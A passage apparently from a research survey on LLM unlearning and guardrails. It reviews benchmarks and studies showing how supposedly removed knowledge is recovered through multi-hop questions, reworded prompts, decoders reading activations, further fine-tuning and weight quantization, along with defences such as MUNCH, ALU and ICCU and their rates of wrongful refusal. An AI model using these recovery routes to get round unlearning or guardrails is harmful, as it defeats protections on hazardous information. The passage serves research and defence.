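All five methods that Wei and colleagues tested change the model's weights, as do the approaches that Wang and colleagues compared. Neither study rebuilt the supporting facts for a model protected by a guardrail prompt or a filter, so there is no direct evidence of how guardrails would score on their measures.

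The closest case to a guardrail in the study by Wu and colleagues is a version of the *Who's Harry Potter?* method that doesn't change the original model's weights. As the model chooses each token, the method lowers the probability of any token that a second copy, heavily trained on the target, would favour more than the original does. It had the worst results of the four methods, with accuracy between 0.07 and 0.21 at the required recall, depending on the model. This is little evidence about ordinary guardrails, however, because they don't work by comparing two models' probabilities.

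A hypothetical example shows why the choice of guardrail would matter. Suppose the target is the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, and the judge gives it 5 out of 5 when no defence is in place. The model also knows that Jack Torrance is a character in the novel and that King created him. A tester has chosen 20 harmless related facts, 15 of them about the novel.

If a filter blocks only the statement that King wrote the novel, the direct score is (5 − 0) / 5 = 1.0, a perfect result. But the model still gives both facts about Jack Torrance. If the judge gives those facts a 4, the subgraph score is (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2. The table compares this filter with two others.

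| Hypothetical filter | Judge's score with the filter | Direct score | Subgraph score | Harmless facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only the target | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 of 20 |
| Blocks every answer about the novel | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 of 20 |
| Blocks the target and the fact that King created Jack Torrance | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 |

All three filters have the same direct score. The second also has a perfect subgraph score, but only because it blocks almost everything nearby, much as some of the unlearning methods did. The third withholds one premise, as a database censor would. To build it, the developer would have to find every path to the target, and a well-known novel has many.

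Prompt-based guardrails are harder to predict. The prompt that Shah and colleagues tested hid most of the neighbouring facts, which could produce a good subgraph score but with heavy collateral loss. But it hid them inconsistently, so the score could still be poor, because a judge needs only one complete path to infer the target.

A prompt-based guardrail would be simple to test in this way, because the tester could put the guardrail's instruction before each question to be answered Yes, No or Unknown. A filter would need a different procedure, because a refusal doesn't come with probabilities for the three answers. The tester could count each refusal as "Unknown", but would then have to check whether the pattern of refusals reveals the secret.

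### GONE

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, did include a prompt-based guardrail in a benchmark built from a knowledge graph. They don't rebuild a subgraph from the model's answers or use a judge. They ask several kinds of question about each fact to forget, so that one test can separate three effects:

- direct removal, which they test with plain and reworded questions;
- leakage through reasoning, which they test with reversed questions and with chains of two or three facts;
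- collateral loss, which they test with questions about other facts that the model should keep.

The benchmark has 1,614 questions about facts to forget, covering 212 entities from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge. The multi-hop questions use only Wikidata, because common-sense relations often have several right answers. The unlearning methods train only on the plain questions, so a correct answer to any other type shows knowledge that the training did not remove.

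The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The main score is 1 minus the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's reply, so a higher score means less disclosure. For facts the model is meant to keep, a higher number means that it still gives the right answer.

| Defence | Plain | Reworded | Reversed | Multi-hop | Facts to keep | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0% |
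| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0% |
| Prompt | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 71.5% |

NPO shows why separate scores are useful, because it hid many of the answers to plain questions but few of those to reversed ones. For example, a model might no longer name a country's capital but still name the country when given the capital.

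The prompt seems to have done far better than NPO at preventing leakage through reasoning, which contradicts the results of Shah and colleagues. The prompt's wording probably explains the difference. In their example, Dahal and colleagues tell the model that it doesn't know the answer to "this question" and should refuse. A model that follows this instruction will refuse a multi-hop question without recognizing that it leads to a forbidden fact. Shah and colleagues named the forbidden person in their prompt and left the model to work out which questions were relevant, which is much closer to how a developer would use a guardrail.

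The scores for facts to keep fit this explanation, since they fell from 0.728 to 0.273 with the prompt. On a second model, Mistral-7B, they fell only from 0.653 to 0.606, although the prompt still scored 0.967 on multi-hop questions. It's hard to see how such a general instruction could be so selective, so the example may not represent every prompt the researchers used. The prompt also accounts for only part of the multi-hop score, because Mistral scored 0.582 without any defence. It was already getting many of these questions wrong, even though the benchmark was supposed to include only questions that the untouched models could answer.

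The scores have other weaknesses. A refusal, a wrong answer and gibberish can all count as perfect forgetting. Every published chain pattern ends in a country, a city or a language, as in a question about the citizenship of a film's director, so the model may guess some answers correctly. NPO also raised Llama's score from 0.728 to 0.938 on the facts the model was meant to keep. Unlearning can't teach a model new facts about a subject, so the score must partly depend on how the model words its answers.

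To measure collateral loss, Dahal and colleagues chose facts about the same subject that could not help anyone infer the target. If the target is a prize that Einstein won, the test might ask where he was born but not about anything connected with the prize. They required each answer to be more than three links from the target's object in the graph. The test is fair because a defence has no reason to withhold such facts, but it leaves out closer facts that are also harmless, which were often the first to be lost in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

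Distance in a graph may also be a poor guide to what a model will lose. After applying their own unlearning method, Dahal and colleagues measured how similar the retained questions were to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representations. Correct answers had an average probability of 0.75 for the quarter of retained questions most similar to the forgotten ones, and 0.85 for the least similar quarter. *RippleBench* (2025) uses Wikipedia to test for unintended changes near the hazardous biology in WMDP. It lets researchers measure distance by counting links in a graph or by comparing the content of texts, because many unlearning methods respond to words that occur together rather than to formal relations.

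*GONE* takes fewer resources to score than Wei and colleagues' method and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But a model would pass *GONE* if it kept every premise and only failed to combine them. Using both tests would be more informative, because a large difference between their results would suggest that the model had become worse at reasoning rather than lost the facts.

### Audit questions from a graph

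Graphs can also show how much of the restricted material a test covers. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, examined MUSE, which tests whether models have forgotten news articles in one version and the Harry Potter novels in the other. They extracted triples from each version's forget set with a program and checked how many matched MUSE's 100 knowledge questions. By a lenient standard, the questions covered 7.1% of the facts in the novels and 0.8% of those in the news articles.

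About a third of the extracted facts in each version also appeared in the retain set, so a model's ability to recall them doesn't show that unlearning failed. Jiang and colleagues removed these facts, then had a language model write roughly four questions for each remaining fact, using the triple and the passage it came from.

| Version | Facts extracted | Facts after removing overlap | Audit questions |
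|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Harry Potter | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

The audit found thousands of correct answers that the original test had missed. On the news articles, the model before unlearning gave 4,688 answers that contained all the words of the reference answer, compared with 33 on MUSE's own questions. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a 142-fold increase in detection, but their audit has nearly 700 times as many questions, and the share of such answers fell from 33% to 6.7%. The audit's questions are therefore no better at exposing failures, but they can locate specific ones across the whole text.

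Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set, reduced the 4,688 correct answers to 3,702, a cut of only 21%. On MUSE's own questions, the same method reduced correct answers from 33 to 18, or 45%. The method therefore looks about twice as effective on the shorter test as on the longer one. Unlearning with task vectors slightly increased the number of correct answers on the longer test, to 4,853.

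Although a test with few questions can overestimate unlearning, leaving in the shared facts can lead to an underestimate. The news audit originally had 126,224 questions, and the model unlearned with task vectors answered 18,166 of them (14.4%) correctly. After the researchers removed the shared facts, the rate fell to 7.0%, so many of the apparent failures had involved facts that the model was supposed to keep.

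Some of the audit questions are wrong. When the researchers checked 100 passages from each version by hand, only 76% of the news triples and 61% of the Harry Potter triples were accurate. The questions were better because the language model could also see the original passage, and the answers agreed with it for 91% of the news questions and 84% of the Harry Potter questions. But with more than 100,000 questions, a 16% error rate still means many thousands of bad ones.

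Each question also tests only one fact, so the audit measures coverage rather than resistance to indirect questions. Jiang and colleagues tested only methods that change the weights, but a developer could use the same questions on a guardrail to see which parts of a text the filter fails to recognize.

Their method of removing overlap has a similar limit, because it removes a fact only if the exact triple appears in the retain set. If the retain set only implies a fact, the audit still includes a question about it and counts a correct answer as a failure. A fairer audit would compare the forget set with the closure of the retain set, which would again require a list of rules.

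## Tests for knowledge the model holds but does not state

Guardrails leave a model's knowledge in place, but it is unclear what knowledge remains after unlearning. The model's ordinary answers aren't enough to determine this, because a model may hold a fact without stating it.

Even a model that nobody has tried to censor may hold knowledge that its outputs don't show. In tests on three open-weight models, a program that read the activations ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the models' own output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For some questions, the activations pointed to the right answer but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. It is unclear how common such gaps are. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) initially reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that activations held more than outputs showed, but they have since retitled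 the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

### Reading the activations

The last step in a language model is a decoder, a large table of weights that turns the final layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, argue that unlearning can silence a model while its activations still carry the fact. (The paper shares only its main title with the study by Wei and colleagues.)

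Suppose the activations *R* shift along some direction *v* depending on the sensitive fact *S*. If a shift along *v* raises every token's score by the same amount, the output probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The fact then has no effect on the output, but a program that reads the activations can still find it. The paper expresses this as two bounds:

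- *I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*/*τ*²)
- *I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ *ε*²*V*

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Z* is the next token and *C* is the text before it. *N* and *V* both measure how much the activations along *v* vary between facts, and *τ*² is the variance of the noise along *v*. *ε* measures how unevenly the token scores respond to a shift along *v*. If *ε* is 0, the output reveals nothing about *S*, even if the activations do. The theorem shows that a model can suppress a fact without losing it, but not that existing unlearning methods work this way.

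The researchers trained a new decoder for each layer of each unlearned model to produce the right answers from that layer's activations. Each decoder was trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%. The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for *TOFU* and two 7-billion-parameter models for MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions, and they rewrote the WMDP questions as open questions.

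For almost every unlearning method tested on *TOFU*, the new decoders recovered more than the models disclosed in their own outputs. On the news articles, they recovered passages that the models no longer reproduced. In one example, three models unlearned with NPO and two related methods were asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. They answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders reading a layer near the end of the same models all gave the correct year, 2005.

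In biology, RMU leaked substantially more to the new decoders than NPO did, although it had looked better on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, with 31.2% correct against NPO's 42.5%. Earlier tests had found almost nothing in RMU's activations, but they used linear probes, small classifiers that only had to pick one of four options. The new decoders wrote whole answers.

A decoder trained on most of the forget set may learn some of the answers from that training. The decoder for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 131 million weights, and *TOFU* has 20 questions about each author, so the decoder could learn facts from the training questions that help with test questions about the same author. The best check would be to train the same decoder on a model that had never seen the forget set, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results are therefore good evidence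 that the model retains more than its outputs show, but weaker evidence of how much it retains.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also suggests that unlearning mainly affects a model's later layers. It compared activations before and after unlearning and found very little change in the first two-thirds of the layers, followed by a sharp divergence in the later ones.

### Low scores caused by the answer format

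A multiple-choice test can also miss knowledge when the model doesn't answer in the required form. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked for this on WMDP's biology questions. They counted an answer as valid only if the model's next token was A, B, C or D, and scored anything else at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

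The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 66.5%. After unlearning with RMU, only 40% of its answers were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored invalid answers at 25%, so the overall score was about 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31%. A second method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had almost the same overall score, but 90% of its answers were valid. The way the researchers scored invalid answers therefore explains part of RMU's low score but little of ELM's.

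RMU's valid answers were still far less accurate than the original model's, and may have come disproportionately from questions that RMU did not recognize as hazardous. Jang and colleagues also scored each model on whichever of the four letters it assigned the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote. The scores hardly changed, so formatting errors were generally not concealing correct answers.

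ELM and RMU differed more when the prompts were reworded. One type of rewording raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, most of the way back to the original score, and linear probes then detected the knowledge in its activations too. No rewording had a comparable effect on RMU or the other six methods. Four of those seven methods had also reduced the model's general ability, which may explain some of their resistance.

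### What further training brings back

A model that quickly relearns a fact may have retained part of it, but training on the forgotten material can also teach the fact again. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the news articles and measured how closely they could then reproduce the text. The score of the model unlearned with NPO rose from 0.3 to 41.5, and the score with its variant SimNPO rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The model had scored 56.3 before any unlearning, so at least part of SimNPO's rise must be new learning.

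The same team's method, PARS, trains the model to resist decoders that read its activations. The score with PARS rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for the method designed to resist retraining. That is about 35% lower, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%.

Training on unrelated material is a better test because it can't supply the missing facts. A researcher ran this test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B in a small independent project. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the extra training. The original model scored 73.2% on hazardous biology.

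| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU variant | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO variant | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

After extra training, the model unlearned with RMU recovered nearly all its lost accuracy. Gradient ascent had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, and the extra training also repaired its general ability, so its gain in accuracy is little evidence about its knowledge of biology in particular.

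*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its method, which is meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After the model was trained further on 400 ordinary examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the method suppresses harmful abilities rather than erasing them.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to inspect, because nobody can yet read a fact directly from the weights of a large model. They trained each network to recognize several logical clauses, then made it forget one. They compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, task vectors, and distillation, in which a new network learns from the old one using only permitted data.

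Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the network from recognizing the clause but left the pattern of weights that encoded it almost unchanged. Further training on only the other clauses restored recognition of the missing clause in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after task vectors. In the task-vector runs analysed in detail, the weights moved almost straight back towards their original values. Distillation produced a different pattern of weights, and training on the other clauses never restored recognition of the missing one.

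All the networks relearned the clause when trained directly on it, typically within 7 passes through the data after gradient ascent and 17 after distillation. A network can therefore relearn forgotten material by training on it, even when little of the original encoding remains. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they show that a model can lose an ability while keeping nearly all the weights that supported it.

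### Genuine and apparent recovery

The independent project also raised doubts about how much knowledge a higher WMDP score represents. The usual scoring is forced choice, in which a program counts whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model doesn't have to explain the answer or even be able to write a sentence. The NPO version produced incoherent text on every subject, yet its measured accuracy rose by more than 22 points.

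In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on these questions. Further training could therefore raise a damaged model's score well above 25% by making it favour longer answers, without recovering any knowledge. This could account for most of the rise in the two NPO versions, but not for RMU's 69.5%.

The researcher therefore read what the models wrote, mainly under a different intervention that altered the activations of the two RMU versions instead of training them further. This intervention had raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for the variant. Only 40% of the changed answers for RMU and 47% for the variant came with reasoning that supported the correct option. The remaining explanations contradicted the chosen option or didn't support it.

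These figures look less damaging when compared with those for questions the same models had answered correctly all along, where the reasoning supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases. Unlearning had evidently damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. The samples were small. A similar check after further training used an even smaller sample, and the researcher knew which condition each answer came from. Forced-choice scores probably overstate recovery, but a substantial part of it seems to be real.

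The project also tested whether unlearning was just a form of refusal. In the RMU variant, another change to the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve the model's biology score. At least in that model, the refusal mechanism was not simply blocking the missing answers.

### Rounding the weights

Developers and users often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. With 4-bit storage, each weight in a group must take one of 16 values. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both round to 0.5, so the stored weight is the same as if unlearning had never happened.

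*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and that the forgotten knowledge returns if rounding cancels most of these changes. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which tested Llama-3.2-1B, only 0.7% of the changes made by gradient ascent and 0.9% of those made by NPO were large enough to survive 4-bit rounding reliably. Both methods included training on the retain set.

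Rounding a model's weights adds no facts, so a specific fact that returns after rounding must still have been in the weights. Its return is therefore clearer evidence of retained knowledge than recovery through retraining, and is consistent with the high recovery rates that Qian and colleagues found for gradient ascent. Someone who rounds the weights only to run the model on a smaller computer could also undo the unlearning by accident.

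Newer unlearning methods can withstand rounding of the model's weights. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning held at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept memorization low on both versions of MUSE at 4 bits. Unlearning that survives rounding may still only suppress the knowledge, because a larger change to the weights doesn't necessarily remove it.

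### Models that never learned the material

Data filtering avoids most of these doubts, because the model never trains on the restricted documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents, and this review used less than 1% of the total computing power.

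To limit guessing, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. They showed no measurable loss on subjects outside biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Training on unrelated text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

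The filtered models still did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' argument. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

These models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version scored above 50% on the original biology questions, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. And 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since building WMDP cost over $200,000.

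For specialized models, the data needed to restore removed knowledge may be easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. This reduced performance on viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. However, most of the relevant sequences are public, and retraining restored performance for less than about $80 in computing costs, even in the largest model.

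Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which can contain useful material alongside the restricted part. Filtering also requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead considers confining unwanted knowledge to a known part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards.

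In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous science and removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The second column gives the amount of medical text a model had to be retrained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The other columns show how much each defence raised the loss on correct answers before retraining, so higher numbers mean worse performance.

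| Defence | Retraining needed (million tokens) | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Suppression during training increased the retraining needed by a factor of about 20, while RMU added little to filtering. In the smallest models, suppression increased it by a factor of only about 3, so the benefit seems to grow with model size. Suppression also caused a small loss of general knowledge and a larger loss in biology, though less than with token filtering or RMU.

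The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the original training data and far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. However, Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which is easier to restore than the ability to answer questions correctly. When they continued retraining past 2.09 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone.

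*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that even completely filtering material out of a model's training data does not determine how quickly the model will learn it later. Fast relearning after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a model retained the knowledge, unless researchers compare its learning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

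### Secrets kept in the prompt

Prompt-based guardrails raise the separate question of whether a model can keep information it is actively using from affecting what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed a second model, usually another copy of the writer, two stories with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Chance accuracy was 50%.

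No story contained its secret word, but many revealed it through their setting or imagery. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the second model chose correctly with the ordinary instruction and with a stronger one to avoid anything associated with the word.

| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
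|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score well below 50% also reveals information, because anyone who notices the pattern can reverse their choice. With the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories so far from the secret that the other story looked like a better match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse". Someone who read the whole set could identify that secret from the lighthouse's absence, much as a user can learn from a database's refusals.

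The stronger instruction made it harder to name the word outright. Given up to 20 guesses per story, the second model found the word in 45 of 210 cases with the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 with the stronger one. Choosing between two stories is much easier, and it matters mainly when an outsider already suspects what the secret is.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion let the second model choose correctly 84% of the time. Earlier evidence, by contrast, indicated that prompt-based guardrails improve as models get better at following instructions. A more capable model may be better at leaving out a forbidden word, even as the word influences more of its choices in a long text.

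The secret in these tests was in the prompt, so the results don't measure how well an instruction hides something the model learned in training. They are still relevant to guardrails that name the person or book a model must not discuss, because those guardrails put the name in the prompt. Leakage also depended on the length of the output. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Brief factual answers and standard refusals are probably also too short to reveal much.

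## Trials of defences designed for indirect questions

Several teams have designed defences for indirect questions. Some of these defences add checks around a model, while others change how unlearning treats facts related to its target.

### Checking each step of a question

After finding that models could still answer most multi-hop questions when one link was unlearned, Choi and colleagues proposed a guardrail called MUNCH to run on top of an unlearned model. Unlearning had worked better on direct questions, so MUNCH turns each multi-hop question back into direct ones. Suppose a model has unlearned who heads the government of the City of Sydney, and a user asks for that person's occupation:

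1. GPT-4o splits the question into "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
2. The original model, as it was before unlearning, answers both parts in order.
3. A program looks up the probability *p* that the unlearned model gives to each of these answers and calculates an uncertainty score, −ln *p*.
4. If either score is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the answer to the last part.

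If unlearning had reduced the probability of the official's name to 0.001, for example, the score would be 6.9, while an occupation with a probability of 0.5 would score 0.7. With a threshold between the two, MUNCH would refuse because of the first part alone. To save computation, the system keeps a list of the forgotten facts and skips the uncertainty calculation when part of a question closely matches one.

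The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions, in percent, before and after the researchers added MUNCH to each unlearned model.

| Unlearning method | Llama, forget | Llama, retain | Phi, forget | Phi, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 88.3 → 6.8 | 93.0 → 80.5 | 80.9 → 10.1 | 85.3 → 73.2 |
| DPO | 90.3 → 6.7 | 95.4 → 80.8 | 91.1 → 11.0 | 95.1 → 82.1 |
| NPO | 90.0 → 7.4 | 95.4 → 86.2 | 88.5 → 10.8 | 90.2 → 76.8 |

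MUNCH blocked most of the leaks but lowered scores on harmless multi-hop questions by 9 to 15 percentage points. One reason is that a single doubtful part is enough to cause a refusal. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless parts, independently, it would refuse 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% of harmless two-part questions and 18.5% of four-part ones.

Much of the protection seems to come from splitting the question rather than unlearning. Choi and colleagues also adapted MeLLo, an older method that splits questions with GPT-4o and compares each answer with a stored list of forgotten facts. Without unlearning, it reduced accuracy on the forget questions from 98.1% to 17.5% with Llama and from 81.4% to 16.7% with Phi. Accuracy on the retain questions fell to 84.8% with Llama and hardly changed with Phi.

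MUNCH needs the original model to produce its answers, so the restricted knowledge stays in the system. It also examines one question at a time, so a user could still collect the premises separately and infer the restricted fact.

### Checking and rewriting the answer

Sanyal and Mandal propose ALU, a defence that works on answers instead of questions. One model answers freely. A second looks for references to anyone on the forget list and writes five versions of the answer without them. GPT-4o then rates each version from 1 to 5 for how well it hides the target and how useful it remains. If the best versions average at least 4, a final model combines them. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal.

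On indirect questions about Harry Potter characters, ALU scored 9.5 out of 10 for protection with GPT-4o, 9.2 with Qwen and 8.2 with Llama. In-context unlearning and the simpler checking model scored between 1.8 and 4.5. Leaving the character's name out of the question barely affected ALU, probably because the name still appears in the first model's answer. Questions that use the blocked name only as a middle step are harder, because an answer such as "Maine" contains no name to find. GPT-4o also graded the results, so ALU had already selected answers that the grader was likely to approve.

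Sanyal and Mandal also compared the three guardrails on Qwen-2.5 14B using direct questions. Each cell shows the overlap with the correct wording, first for forget questions (lower is better) and then for retain questions (higher is better).

| Guardrail | 20 *TOFU* authors | WMDP chemistry | 100 historical people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 0.478 / 0.492 | 0.112 / 0.410 | 0.227 / 0.790 |
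| Checking model | 0.263 / 0.562 | 0.272 / 0.609 | 0.115 / 0.553 |
| ALU | 0.057 / 0.761 | 0.000 / 0.560 | 0.000 / 0.986 |

ALU did worse than the checking model only on the chemistry questions it should have answered. The researchers read its replies and found that putting a compound on the forget list also stopped ALU from answering questions indirectly related to that compound. They consider this desirable, and it may sometimes be necessary, but it also means that ALU fails to answer some legitimate questions.

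To measure wrongful refusals, the researchers put 75 *TOFU* names on the list and asked 100 questions unrelated to any of them. A 3-billion-parameter model wrongly withheld seven answers, and larger models withheld fewer. Unrelated questions are the least likely to be refused wrongly, so the test gives little evidence about refusals of harmless facts close to a target.

ALU took 36 seconds in a timing test with 200 names, compared with 61 for in-context unlearning and 4,017 for NPO. With 20 names, in-context unlearning took 9 seconds, while ALU's time hardly changes with the length of the list. NPO is slow because it requires training, but the developer trains only once per set of requests, whereas ALU needs several model calls for every answer. The paper says that ALU never leaked indirectly, but it also reports a few indirect references when the list had about 1,000 names.

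### Rules drawn from forget requests

ICCU, which Pan and Wang designed for forget requests that keep arriving, replaces the list of names with written rules. For each request, a program groups the forget items by meaning, and a language model writes one rule describing each group. The developer can delete the original items, keeping only the rules and each group's centre, a list of numbers representing its average meaning. New requests add rules without changing the old ones, and the developer can withdraw a request by deleting its rules.

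The program first measures how far the meaning of a user's question is from the nearest centres. If it is far away, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether any apply. The table shows the percentage of questions refused with Llama-3-8B.

| Questions | Prompted filter | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 39.5 | 96.8 |
| Hazardous computer security | 63.7 | 97.1 |
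| Hazardous chemistry | 32.8 | 93.4 |
| General knowledge | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| 20 *TOFU* authors to forget | 50.7 | 92.5 |
| Other *TOFU* authors | 14.8 | 0.6 |

The trained classifier did slightly better on *TOFU*, but it needs labelled examples of what to retain. ICCU also refused at least 94.5% of the Russian translations that had defeated the classifier, because it compares meanings across languages.

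ICCU wrongly refuses fewer questions when it uses both of its checks than when it uses either alone. On general knowledge questions, it wrongly refused 5.0% when it only measured distance and 27.4% when it only read the rules. Running both checks added little delay, taking 45 milliseconds for a general question and 146 milliseconds for one on hazardous biology.

The hazardous science results are probably optimistic, because ICCU seems to have derived its rules from the same questions it later had to refuse. Its source material contained 1,273 items on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, the same numbers as in WMDP's test. The classifier that almost matched RMU on hazardous biology had a similar advantage.

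Pan and Wang tested rewording, translation and two kinds of jailbreak, but not chains of facts. A chain that starts from a distant subject could be a problem for ICCU, because the first check might treat the question as too far from any forbidden topic, and ICCU would then never apply its rules.

### Unlearning the premises too

A database censor can protect a secret by withholding one of the facts that imply it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, tested a similar idea for unlearning. In their example, even after a model had unlearned that a patient called John has diabetes, someone could infer the diagnosis from his regular insulin injections.

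They invented 12 people with 10 attributes each, and wrote one target fact and one related fact for each attribute. They then compared three versions of Llama-2-7B:

- A model trained on both kinds of fact that unlearned only the targets remembered more of the targets than the other two.
- A model trained and unlearned only on the targets forgot them better.
- A model trained on both kinds of fact that also unlearned both forgot the targets better than the first model, while keeping about as much general ability.

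Wang and colleagues conclude that the first model rebuilt the targets from the related facts. That is plausible, but training on more facts about the same people may also have strengthened the model's memory of the targets. The third model also went through more unlearning than the first.

For a real model, nobody can list every related fact, so UIPE tries to unlearn them without a list. Unlearning a target changes the weights in one direction, and related facts often depend on weights in similar directions. If *v* is the change and *c* is the cosine similarity between its direction and a related fact's, the change has a component of |*v*| × *c* along the related fact's direction. UIPE extends the change in the same direction. If *c* is 0.3, doubling the change increases that component from 0.3|*v*| to 0.6|*v*|.

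The method improved several forms of gradient ascent on *TOFU*. But two facts can be similar in the weights without one implying the other, so extending the change can also erase harmless facts that no one could use to infer the target.

### Keeping neighbouring facts in place

The method that Dahal and colleagues proposed with their benchmark *GONE* also uses the facts around a target, but tries to preserve them. They call it Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS). For each target, a program selects ten nearby facts from a knowledge graph, choosing those closest in meaning. Training then minimizes

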